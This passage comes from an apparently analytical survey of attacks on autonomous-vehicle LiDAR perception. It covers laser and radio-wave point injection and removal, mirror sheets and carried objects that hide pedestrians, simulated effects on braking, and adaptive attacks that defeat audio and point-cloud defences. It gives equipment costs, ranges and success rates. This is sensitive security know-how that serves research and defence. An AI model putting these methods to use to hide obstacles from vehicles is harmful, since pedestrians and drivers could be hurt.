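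These studies also assumed that the equipment could place a chosen pattern accurately, which Sato and colleagues say nobody had clearly demonstrated. The 75% is therefore a result about the detector, assuming a capable enough laser, and not the success rate of a complete physical attack.

Better equipment soon made the calculation unnecessary. PLA-LiDAR, a laser attack tested on two rotating sensors, injected up to 4,200 points. It replays recorded measurements of real objects, so the false points have a realistic shape. According to Zhang and colleagues, it caused false detections at rates of 51% to 98% on two common detectors, PointPillars, which divides space into vertical columns, and SECOND, which divides it into small boxes.

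Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points, spanning more than 80 degrees, into the VLP-16's point cloud to draw a car, a person and text.

| Attack | Means | Points injected | What they formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Laser | about 60 | Pattern calculated against the detector |
| Sun and colleagues | Laser | 140 to 200 | Sparse vehicle pattern |
| PLA-LiDAR | Laser | up to 4,200 | Recorded objects |
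| Sato and colleagues | Laser | over 6,000 | Chosen shapes |
| Jin and colleagues | Radio waves | over 16,000 | Ring around the sensor |

An attacker who can add thousands of points to a LiDAR scan doesn't have to find a weakness in the detector, because the points can form the shape of a car, and labeling that shape a car is correct.

A weak result may also reflect the attacker's optics rather than a limit of the sensor. In an earlier study, outdoor injection produced fewer than 1,000 points at 8 metres and beyond, which the researchers attributed to daylight. Sato and colleagues injected 6,514 points at 10 metres in daylight, slightly more than indoors, and suspect that the earlier team's beam had spread out too much.

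### Radio waves instead of light

The largest number in the table, Jin and colleagues' 16,000 points, comes from a different physical effect. Wires and circuits inside a LiDAR act as unintended antennas, so a strong radio signal can create false electrical pulses that the sensor registers as echoes. The 16,000 points formed a wall all around a VLP-16, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the attack can imitate an object. In a separate test, they injected the shape of a pedestrian into both the VLP-16 and the RS-16, a similar rotating sensor from RoboSense.

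Radio waves can also erase points. The interference overwhelms the receiver at some frequencies and corrupts the sensor's internal monitoring at others. The VLP-16's temperature reading, which should have been about 40 °C, jumped between −200 °C and 150 °C, and the points disappeared. Jin and colleagues conclude that a safety mechanism detected a fault and treated the sensor's measurements as invalid.

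Interference from an antenna 30 centimetres away removed all the points from two of the five sensors tested, the VLP-16 and RS-16. The other three, including two models that carmakers install in current vehicles, lost only some of theirs. The interference also shut down two of the older models, and a sensor shut down this way stays off until someone restarts it. The shutdown worked only from 30 centimetres away on the VLP-16 and 50 centimetres on the other model.

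For a more realistic test, Jin and colleagues put a VLP-16 on a campus road and tried to hide a car from PointPillars, with everything stationary. An attempt succeeded if the detector missed the car. From up to 1.5 metres away, the antenna could stand in any direction. Close to the line between the sensor and the car, the attack worked from up to 5.5 metres. Jin and colleagues put the range of laser attacks at more than 30 metres, but a laser needs careful aim, whereas the antenna, at 1 metre, could point 35 degrees to the side and still hide the car. (They also hid a car from a slowly moving vehicle.)

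### What newer sensors changed

Nearly all earlier laser experiments used the VLP-16, which dates from 2016. Sato and colleagues examined nine sensors, three older ones from Velodyne and six newer ones from other makers. Several of the newer models vary the time between pulses at random. One, the XT32 from Hesai, sends its pulses in pairs and appears to use the gap between the two to recognise its own light. Manufacturers added these features to prevent interference between LiDARs on neighbouring cars, not to stop attackers.

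Random timing prevents synchronisation because the attacker can no longer predict the next pulse. The interval between the Livox Horizon's pulses, for example, varies by about 0.3 microseconds. Light travels 90 metres in that time, so a false point can land up to 45 metres from where the attacker wanted it. On the newer sensors, Sato and colleagues could therefore only fire pulses rapidly and count the points they disturbed. They report results for seven of the nine sensors.

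| Sensor | Protection | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | None, but fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | 113 |

The removal figures are for the high-frequency method. Sensors record very different numbers of points, so the raw counts cannot be used to rank them by safety. The OS1-32's figure of 28 points is also misleading. The researchers had no laser suited to this sensor's unusual wavelength, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of its random timing.

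Only the VLP-16, the sensor on which researchers had based their threat model for years, allowed an attacker to inject a chosen shape. The VLP-32c has no random timing, but it fires two lasers at once, so every false point appears with a second one at the same distance.

To test the effect on detection, Sato and colleagues simulated the measured errors in a scene with a car 0 to 14 metres ahead, using five detectors trained on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes. They counted an injection as successful if the detector reported any object that overlapped the false car at all, which is a lenient criterion. Without random timing, injections succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases. With the random timing of the five newer sensors that have it, the average success rates fell to between 16% and 34%.

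The training data mattered more than the choice of detector. PointPillars trained on the nuScenes driving dataset detected the false car every time, despite the random timing. It did so in 90% of cases when trained on Lyft's dataset, but in only 16% when trained on Waymo's. The nuScenes and Lyft versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points. This helps them detect distant traffic, but it also means that a badly scattered imitation still has enough points to be recognised as a car.

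The fingerprint, by contrast, worked much better against removal than against injection. By chance, 2.1% of the false pulses matched the XT32's fingerprint, which would leave about 42 points of a 2,000-point car. In the simulation, keeping only 100 random points of the false car reduced the success of injection by 3% on average, and the loss became substantial only at about ten points. Removal was harder because taking about a hundred points away from a real car leaves most of it in place. The fingerprint cut the average success of removal by 63% compared with the VLP-16, while the random timing of the Helios cut it by 35%. The criterion for removal was strict, since any detection that overlapped the real car counted as a failed removal.

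Sato and colleagues also tried high-frequency removal outdoors on real vehicles. The attack hid five vehicles in front of the sensor from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds without interruption.

Zhang and colleagues describe a later version of the attack that targets a smaller area by firing the laser only while the sensor is scanning the object to be hidden. In tests by Sato's team, it removed every point in a 20-degree sector and 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector. The attacker must still detect the sensor's pulses to know when to start, and when they are missed, that scan remains intact. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which proposes a better-protected sensor chip, adaptive attacks of this kind remain effective against LiDARs with timing fingerprints.

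The newer features have worked better against injection. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which targets a vehicle's estimate of its own position, requires knowing the scan pattern in advance, and the paper says random timing or pulse signatures would probably limit it. It suggests returning to relays, which react to each pulse instead of predicting it, but false points could then once again not appear closer than the attacker. On current sensors, making a real car vanish is therefore a more credible threat than making a false one appear at a chosen spot.

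### Objects that deceive without a signal

An attacker who uses a physical object doesn't have to time or aim laser pulses at the sensor. The sensor measures the object with its own light, so random pulse timing and pulse fingerprints don't stop the attack. The effect also persists across repeated scans because it comes from the object's shape. To design the object, the attacker computes which points the sensor would record from a given shape, then adjusts the shape until the detector makes the desired mistake.

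In 2020, Tu and colleagues designed such an object for a vehicle's roof. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* reports that it hid the whole vehicle from LiDAR detection in 80% of cases. Cao and colleagues later extended the idea to objects that both a camera and a LiDAR would miss. Attackers can make these objects with a 3D printer, and Jin and colleagues note that people are unlikely to recognise them as an attack.

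The exact shape may not be necessary. According to Jin and colleagues, research on hiding objects, including work by Zhu and colleagues, found that the position of the added points matters more than the shape they form. An attacker can then place ordinary objects at calculated positions.

*SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2022) points out that lasers, shaped objects and placed objects can all produce the same false points, so an attack that works with one technique should be possible with another. But the techniques suit different attackers, because a laser can be switched on for one car, whereas an object affects every vehicle that passes and remains as evidence.

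### A mirror on the road

*Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) created a false car by removing points from the point cloud of an empty road. A mirror sheet about as long as a car was laid flat on the ground. It reflects the laser pulses away from the sensor, which leaves a hole in the cloud like the shadow behind a real vehicle. In tests at up to 14 metres, the sheet removed an average of 96.5% to 99.8% of the points, depending on which of five sensors was used.

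The hole fools some detectors because of how people labelled the training data. In KITTI, annotators also marked cars that the LiDAR could not see. Of its 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no LiDAR points, and about 10% have ten or fewer. A detector trained on these examples can learn to treat a gap of the right shape as a car.

Kobayashi and colleagues chose the sheet's size in a simulator by counting how often PointPillars reported a car at distances from 7 to 17 metres. They then tested the sheet on a real road with an Ouster OS1-64 sensor at about the height of a car's roof, and kept the sheet and the sensor still. They recorded 50 scans at each distance and counted a scan as a success if the detector reported an object on the empty sheet.

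| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

All fifty scans came from one position, so they were not independent trials. The 100% result shows that the false car was stable at that spot, not that the attack would work on every road. The effective range was also narrower than in simulation, where PointPillars detected the false car at every distance from 11 to 21 metres. The simulated sheet returned no light, while the handmade one had uneven patches and at 13 metres still returned 16% as many points as asphalt.

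The false car also disappears as the vehicle gets close, because the sensor's lowest beams pass over the nearest stretch of road. At 50 km/h, a car travels from 15 to 10 metres away in about 0.4 seconds. Even if the attack worked everywhere between 20 and 5 metres, the distances at which it failed, the false car would last only about 1.1 seconds. Tests with a stationary sensor can't show how driving software would react to an obstacle that appears so briefly. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) criticises this field for limited real-world testing and short evaluations.

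The sheet has to suit both the sensor and the detector. In simulations of a 128-beam sensor, the false car appeared at 4 to 12 metres and again from 21 metres, but not at 14 to 18 metres, where the beams hit the ground closer together. The VLP-16, the easiest sensor to attack with lasers, probably has too few beams on the road to register the hole properly. PointRCNN, a detector that examines individual points instead of cells, never detected the false car.

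PointPillars also resisted the mirror attack when it was trained on nuScenes or Lyft data, which label only objects that contain LiDAR points. In Sato and colleagues' simulation, training on these same two datasets made it most vulnerable to injected points. A detector that needs at least a few points to detect a car does not report one where the points are missing, but it does report one where a few injected points imitate a car. The mirror attack became much less effective when Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI by a similar rule, which supports their explanation.

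Bad weather weakens the attack. Water droplets on the sheet reflect some of the light back to the sensor, so the hole fills with points and loses its shape. Wind can move the sheet, passing vehicles can bend it, and dirt or scratches spoil the reflection.

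## Tests on driving data, in simulation and on moving vehicles

A detector that misses a car in one scan does not necessarily cause a crash. A LiDAR typically scans the road ten times a second, and several programs process each scan before the brakes respond. The detector draws boxes around the objects it finds, sometimes with the help of camera images (sensor fusion). A tracker links the boxes from successive scans and estimates each object's speed. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and the controller steers and brakes accordingly. Later steps can correct an early error, for example when a camera shows a car that the LiDAR has lost. They can also make it worse, because a tracker that briefly loses a car may have to estimate its speed from scratch.

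The vehicle's speed determines how long an attacker has to keep the error going. At 60 km/h, a car covers 16.7 metres a second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, its braking distance is

v² / 2a = 16.7² / (2 · 7) ≈ 20 metres

At constant speed, the car would cover those 20 metres in 1.2 seconds. To make it hit a pedestrian, an attacker therefore has to hide the pedestrian only until the car is 20 metres away. If the software then detects the pedestrian but takes half a second to start braking, the car still hits them at almost 40 km/h. At 5 km/h, the same brakes can stop the car in 14 centimetres, so the attack has to work almost until contact. An attack that causes a false stop doesn't have to last as long, because the false obstacle is needed only until the car brakes.

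### Attacks replayed on recorded drives

The ATLAS benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests detectors on recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo. It uses 195 drives of about 20 seconds each, or roughly 39,000 scans. The researchers altered these scans in twelve ways to produce more than 460,000 point clouds.

Six of the versions contain false cars. The program takes the points of a real car from elsewhere in the data and places them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle. On each beam where a false point and a real surface overlap, it keeps only the closer one. The false car has between 100 and 1,000 points and either moves along with the vehicle or stays at one spot on the road. It appears for 3.2 seconds, disappears for as long, and then returns.

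In the other six versions, the program deletes points from a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real car. It deletes 90% to 100% of the points in the sector, depending on the width, and leaves some scans intact, to match tests of targeted high-frequency removal on a real sensor.

Of the nine detectors tested, LoGoNet also uses camera images, and four combine several successive scans. The table shows the results for the most convincing false car, which has 500 to 1,000 points and stays in place, and for the widest removal sector. The clean score measures detection on unaltered data, and higher is better.

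| Detector | Scans used | Clean score | False cars detected | Real cars missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
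| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

These rates depend on a strict criterion. A false car counts as detected only if the volume shared by the detector's box and the intended box is at least 70% of the volume they cover together. A real car counts as missed if no box reaches the same overlap with it. For a car 4.5 metres long, a correctly sized box placed 0.8 metres too far forward fails, although a planner would still brake for it. ATLAS therefore probably overstates the danger of removal and understates that of injection.

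The miss rates in the table also depend on how many points are left. In the 60-degree sector, a tenth of the points remain, and the detectors that use several scans make better use of them. In the 20-degree sector, where the program deletes every point, all nine detectors missed the car in at least 94% of cases.

### Why better detectors accept more false cars

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better clean scores resist removal better but are more vulnerable to injection. They support this with a strong relationship between the rankings for robustness to removal and robustness to injection (R² = 0.87, meaning that a straight line accounts for 87% of the variation). But that relationship does not include the clean score.

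The number of scans seems to explain the pattern better than the clean score does. DSVT scores almost as well as MSF-8f on clean data, but it detected the false car in 37% of cases, while MSF-8f detected it in 54%. When CenterPoint used four scans instead of one, its clean score rose by only 3.4 points, yet it detected false cars 13 percentage points more often and missed real ones 18 points less often. MSF and PTT take their initial boxes from CenterPoint-4f, so the four detectors most vulnerable to injection are not independent.

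Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness against injection to a common training method. Engineers often copy the points of cars from one recorded scene into another to give the detector more training examples. Some copies end up where a real LiDAR could not have recorded them, such as behind a solid object. The detector may learn to accept any car-shaped group of points, even if the rest of the scan contradicts it. An attacker who injects a recorded car produces almost the same input.

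To separate this explanation from the effect of memory, the researchers added a module to PHiM that predicts which parts of the scene should contain something and filters out points that do not fit. With the module, removal was slightly less successful in all six settings, but the detector accepted more false cars in five of them. The researchers take this as evidence that the training method is responsible. They did not test this directly by retraining a detector without the copied cars, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

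Using several scans gives a detector only limited protection, because it relies mostly on the latest one. In one removal test, a single attacked scan raised CenterPoint-4f's miss rate from zero to about 47%, and four in a row raised it to about 90%. One clean scan then lowered it to 15%, although the other three scans it used were still attacked. PTT's miss rate fell from about 85% to 10% in the same situation. To keep a car hidden, an attacker therefore has to succeed in nearly every scan.

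Raising a detector's confidence threshold for reporting an object would not remove all the false cars, because for most detectors at least a fifth of the false detections had a confidence above 0.7. The attack would also be hard to notice in an ordinary accuracy test, since even the most convincing false car lowered CenterPoint's overall score only from 65.7 to 65.2.

### From false detections to braking

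ATLAS does not test how a car would respond to the detector's boxes. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) studies this in simulation with two common safety systems, adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The emergency system brakes when the time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, falls below 1.2 seconds. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 60 km/h, this happens at 20 metres, the same distance as in the braking example.

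In 720 runs without an attack, the simulated car never crashed in highway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins or encounters with parked vehicles. When the detector lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of the highway runs. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. A false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of these it lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When detections flickered from scan to scan, the car often alternated between braking and accelerating.

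Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive scans before the controller triggered emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. When the controller slowed the vehicle in response to unstable detections, the highway crash rate after an object disappeared fell from 27.3% to 9.4%, but trips took 6.8% longer.

The three-scan rule delays the car's reaction by 0.2 seconds, the time from the first scan to the third at ten scans a second. A car at 60 km/h travels another 3.3 metres in that time. The rule also helps an attacker who is hiding a real object, because the car ignores the object if the attack fails only in an occasional scan.

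The study by Ganiuly and colleagues usefully describes how controllers fail, but its percentages are weak evidence about real attacks. They inserted errors after the detector and did not simulate an object or laser that would cause them. They also do not name their simulator, and they cite a general overview of LiDAR technology for the claim that attacks cause these kinds of error.

### People carrying large objects

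In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated the sensor data as well. They placed 3D models of pedestrians in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and tested six detectors. In one of three scenes, the detectors found 81% to 91% of ordinary pedestrians but only 21% to 38% of those combined with objects such as boxes or umbrellas. Changing the pedestrian's own shape or reflectivity had a smaller effect, which varied between detectors.

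Their attack searches for the most effective combination of a verb, an object and a pose, such as a person holding an umbrella on their head. A generative model turns the description into a 3D shape. The attack then places the shape in a LiDAR scan and uses gradients from the detector to adjust the description. The researchers limited the attack to 13 real objects so that people could recreate the result without a 3D printer.

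In the physical test, participants walked either towards a stationary vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR or across the sensor's view. The attack counted as a success if the detector drew no box on the person, or one with less than 10% overlap. It succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases when the person walked towards the vehicle, depending on the detector, and in 72% to 83% when the person walked across the sensor's view.

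Optimisation accounts for only part of the attack's success. In a separate comparison averaged over the six detectors, randomly chosen descriptions succeeded 71% of the time and optimised ones 88%. The detectors apparently have trouble with people carrying bulky things, even when no one intends an attack. The object's points remain in the cloud, so software that brakes for any solid obstacle, without having to recognise a pedestrian, should still respond. Li and colleagues did not test such software or a vehicle's brakes.

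### A pedestrian hidden from a car at 60 km/h

Earlier laser attacks hit targets moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a device that can follow a LiDAR on a faster car. Object recognition with an ordinary camera failed at 10 metres and beyond, so they used an infrared camera, which shows the LiDAR's laser light as a bright spot. A motor turns the attack lasers towards that spot. An aiming error of one degree puts the lasers 1.7 metres off target at a distance of 100 metres.

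The researchers set up the device beside a straight, flat private road, about 10 metres beyond a pedestrian. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards them, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device. The researchers tested two current sensors. They used high-frequency removal against the Livox Horizon, which has random pulse timing, and the later, targeted version of that attack against Hesai's AT128, which has pulse fingerprints.

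The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The figures without an attack are 100% minus the published detection rates, and those under attack are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
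| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

Against the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, too close to stop. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack. But the 96% comes from few measurements. If the sensor scanned ten times a second, four runs would give about 24 scans between 30 and 20 metres, so a single detection would lower the rate from 100% to 96%.

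The evidence that the attack works against the fingerprinted sensor is weaker. Sato and colleagues report that the attack's success fell to 50% at 20 to 30 metres, mainly because their equipment missed some of the sensor's pulses. But the detector missed the pedestrian about as often at that distance without an attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there. It was clearly effective at 30 metres and beyond. A car that detects the pedestrian at 30 metres has 10 metres more than its braking distance, which leaves 0.6 seconds to react.

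Sato and colleagues also injected a false wall into the readings of the older VLP-32c on a car moving at 60 km/h. When the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall's position, the sensor recorded about 1,000 false points on average. In both experiments, a human controlled the car and the pedestrian stood 2 metres outside the lane. The experiments show that the attacker can aim well enough at this speed, but not that driving software would have hit anyone.

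### Vehicles that software controlled

The team used a small research vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar and Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. When the lasers removed the mock car's points, the vehicle drove into it. In another test, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

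The top speed was 5 km/h in the removal test and 15 km/h in the injection test, and Sato and colleagues report no success rates for these runs. A low speed makes aiming easier, but it also requires the attack to hide the mock car almost until contact. Autoware detected obstacles in these tests by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. The crash happened because the attack left hardly any points to group, so it did not depend on any weakness of a learned model.

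A mirror can cause a false stop much more cheaply. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used square mirror tiles that cost about $60 in total. When a laser pulse hits an upright mirror, it may bounce to another surface and return by the same route. The sensor calculates position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it records a point behind the mirror. If the mirror is 5 metres away and the other surface is 4 metres from the mirror, the point appears 9 metres away.

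The researchers placed the mirrors at an intersection and let Autoware drive a Kia Soul towards them at 8 km/h. This vehicle had a 128-beam LiDAR and used CenterPoint as its detector. With two mirror tiles, Autoware reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six the confidence rose to 74%.

In the driving tests with six tiles, the vehicle stopped for the false object at all three mirror angles. At 30 degrees, the object appeared so late that the vehicle braked abruptly near the end of its turn. At 45 degrees, the vehicle stopped early in the turn, and at 60 degrees it stopped before the turn. Yahia and colleagues describe the successful attacks but do not say how many attempts failed.

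They also simulated the consequences in CARLA. The car braked from about 25 km/h to a standstill in roughly a second, and the car behind hit it in all three mirror configurations they list. That outcome depends heavily on the car behind, which used simple rules to keep its distance. A driver who leaves more space, or a better emergency braking system, might avoid the crash.

Mirrors can also hide objects, but the evidence for this is more limited. With the vehicle stationary, a mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres away removed the cone from the point cloud, and Autoware marked the space as free. Yahia and colleagues did not let the software drive towards the cone, and a vehicle that did so would have hit the mirror first.

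### What cameras and other sensors add

A laser aimed at the LiDAR does not add a false car to the camera image or remove a real one, so fusion can expose the attack if the software compares the sensors and handles disagreement well. In ATLAS, LoGoNet received unaltered camera images but still accepted 37% of the most convincing false cars, a higher rate than three of the four LiDAR-only detectors that used a single scan. LoGoNet uses the images to enrich the LiDAR data and has no step that rejects objects missing from the camera images.

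Adding such a step involves a trade-off. If a car with one camera and one LiDAR brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to cause a false stop. If the car brakes only when both agree, the reverse is true. With a third sensor, such as radar, the car could follow the majority and withstand an attack on any one of them. This assumes the other two work well at that moment, which may not be true of a camera at night or a radar facing a stationary object.

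An attacker can also target several sensors at once. In 2021, Cao and colleagues made objects that both a camera and a LiDAR fail to detect. A second LiDAR may add little protection against laser attacks. Sato and colleagues point out that LiDARs interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so a vehicle with several probably covers each direction with only one. An attacker could also use several devices.

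Checking for false or missing objects does not address attacks on localisation, such as D-SLAMSpoof. Many automated vehicles estimate their position by matching LiDAR scans to a stored map. If false points shift the match, the car may steer towards the wrong place even if it detects every other vehicle correctly. Satellite positioning, wheel sensors or lane markings in the camera image could reveal the error, if the software gives them enough weight.

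### From research vehicles to commercial fleets

The tests on software-controlled vehicles used Autoware at 5 to 15 km/h and took obstacle data from a single LiDAR. The test at 60 km/h used newer sensors but no driving software. None of these experiments combined high speed, automated control, several kinds of sensor and a current LiDAR.

Some of the results should carry over to commercial vehicles. If a laser can remove points from a fleet's sensor, the points will disappear whatever software the company runs. How the vehicle responds depends on the rest of its system. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures, and the random scatter of points during their removal attack should be easy to recognise. A vehicle that detects the scatter could slow down, which would shorten its braking distance even if it never detected the hidden pedestrian.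 In the braking example, slowing to 30 km/h reduces the distance from 20 metres to 5.

The attack also has practical limits. Sato and colleagues estimate that the device costs about $2,300, plus $10,000 for a signal generator and power supply, and say that building it takes considerable engineering skill. The version they tested cannot track a sensor up and down, so it needs a flat road and a known sensor height. Before publishing, they informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight automated-driving developers. One carmaker asked them to delay publication while it investigated the impact. This suggests that the company could not immediately rule out a problem, but it does not show that its vehicles were vulnerable.

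## Defences and mathematical guarantees, tested against informed attackers

A defence can stop every attack in an experiment and still fail against the first attacker who knows about it. The simplest test takes adversarial examples made on an unprotected model, passes them through the defence and counts how many still work. Many of these examples are so fragile that almost any change ruins them. An adaptive attack puts the defence inside the optimisation. If T is a transformation that the defender applies before the model f, the two kinds of attacker solve different problems:

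unaware of the defence:  minimise over δ:  |δ|² + c · loss(f(x + δ), t)

aware of the defence:  minimise over δ:  |δ|² + c · loss(f(T(x + δ)), t)

Testing MP3 compression against only the fragile basic examples from 2018 could have made it look like a complete defence. Carlini and Wagner recovered the target phrase by including compression in the attack. Compression rounds values, so a small change to the input may not affect the output. If 43 is rounded to 40, for example, so is 43.1. They therefore computed the gradient as if the extra 0.1 had passed through. Compression was still of some use because it made the attack louder, adding about 15 dB of distortion, or 5.6 times the amplitude.

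Point-cloud defences failed the same kind of test. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) reports a 100% success rate for attacks redesigned around published defences.

Even an adaptive test can't show that a defence is secure, because a better attack may still exist. A test is suspect if the attack gets no stronger when it is allowed to make larger changes to the input. That usually means the search is stuck, perhaps because the defence hides the gradient without removing the weakness.

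### Cleaning and checking speech

Filtering, resampling and compression are meant to destroy a perturbation while leaving the speech intact. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses such transformations to detect attacks by transcribing a recording before and after the transformation and comparing the texts. The two texts should nearly match for ordinary speech and differ for a fragile adversarial example. An attacker who knows this can optimise the perturbation to produce the target phrase both times, by adding the two losses together. This makes the perturbation louder, by an amount that depends on how much of the original sound the transformation discards.

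*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related check, which transcribes the first part of a clip alone and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, such as "please open the window", the two should roughly match. An adversarial example optimised as a whole often fails the check, because the recogniser depends on the later sounds to produce the earlier words of the target phrase. Again, the attacker can add a loss for the shortened clip, averaged over many lengths if the defender cuts at a random point. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented this check and twelve other published defences.

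*Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) aims to make adversarial examples audible rather than eliminate them. It removes sound below the masking threshold, as well as frequencies that speech doesn't need, and trains the recogniser on what remains. The recogniser never receives the sound people can't hear, so an attacker can't hide a perturbation there. In the paper's adaptive tests, the attacks that still worked had clearly audible perturbations, and recognition of ordinary speech suffered little. The defence helps only if a person is listening and finds the sound suspicious, and it offers less protection against attacks that change the speech itself in ways people accept as normal.

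Diffusion purification rebuilds the sound instead of filtering it. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented AudioPure, which adds random noise to a recording and then removes it with a network trained on clean audio. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the network should restore only the speech. An adaptive attacker has to compute gradients through all the denoising steps and average them over many draws of the noise. Wu and colleagues ran such attacks and found AudioPure more robust than earlier methods, but they tested it on recognising single spoken commands. A recogniser that chooses from a short list of words can tolerate restoration errors that would damage a full transcript.

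### Adversarial training and the latest tests on Whisper

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the input. For each training recording x with correct text y, the program first looks for a harmful perturbation and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to transcribe the altered recording correctly:

minimise over θ:  average over recordings of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

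The inner maximisation is an attack repeated throughout training, so the method takes a lot of computation. The model also learns to resist only the kind and size of perturbation that this attack produces.

Liao and colleagues tested four versions of adversarial training on Whisper-small, along with a low-pass filter, WaveGuard, AudioPure and a voting method, PVP Vote. The table gives word error rates on English LibriSpeech recordings and includes only one of the four adversarial training versions. PGD is a standard iterative gradient attack that limits the size of the change to the audio, and MI-FGSM also carries over part of the previous step's direction. The muting clip is the universal sound from Raina and colleagues. The last column shows Liao and colleagues' own attack, which alters speech features and resynthesises the sound.

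| Protection | Clean speech | PGD | MI-FGSM | Muting clip | Altered features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 77.7% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 16.2% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 39.2% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 32.3% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 27.3% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 45.6% | 76.1% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

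Liao and colleagues made every example on the unprotected Whisper-small and then tested it on the protected versions, so none of these attacks was adaptive. The low error rates in the three middle attack columns are therefore weak evidence for the defences. An attacker with the parameters of the adversarially trained model could run PGD on that model directly, and could recompute the muting clip with the low-pass filter in place.

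The last column is much stronger evidence, because a defence that fails against an attacker who ignores it should do no better against one who studies it. The altered features get past adversarial training because they lie outside the set |δ| ≤ ε that the model trained on. Resynthesis can change thousands of samples considerably without changing how the speech sounds. The altered features can also get past a filter or denoiser, since the result resembles ordinary speech rather than speech with added noise.

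The defences also increase recognition errors when nobody attacks. The four versions of adversarial training raised the error rate on clean speech from 4.75% to between 5.70% and 5.86%, a relative increase of 20% to 23%. WaveGuard increased errors by 42%. PVP Vote left clean speech almost unaffected but gave the least protection.

The same study's Mandarin results need more caution. AudioPure's character error rate is 27.7% on clean speech but only 6.0% under the muting attack, and an attack should not improve recognition. Under another attack, VMI-FGSM, seven of the Mandarin error rates equal the English ones multiplied by 1.032. Independent measurements in two languages are unlikely to produce this pattern, so at least some of these figures are probably wrong.

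### Repairing point clouds

Statistical outlier removal deletes a point if its average distance dᵢ to its k nearest neighbours is too large:

dᵢ > μ + α · s

where μ is the mean of these distances over the whole cloud and s is their standard deviation. With μ = 0.05, s = 0.01 and α = 1.1, for example, the filter deletes every point whose average distance is above 0.061. The rule also tells an adaptive attacker what to avoid. The attacker can penalise distances above 0.061 and compute gradients only for the points that survive. Ma, Meng and colleagues published an attack designed for this filter in 2020.

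DUP-Net follows the filter with a network that adds points to fill the gaps. IF-Defense uses a network to represent the object's surface as a continuous function, then moves the points until they fit that surface. Both defences can considerably reduce a classifier's accuracy on unaltered objects. *APC* reports this accuracy for the DGCNN classifier with each defence applied first.

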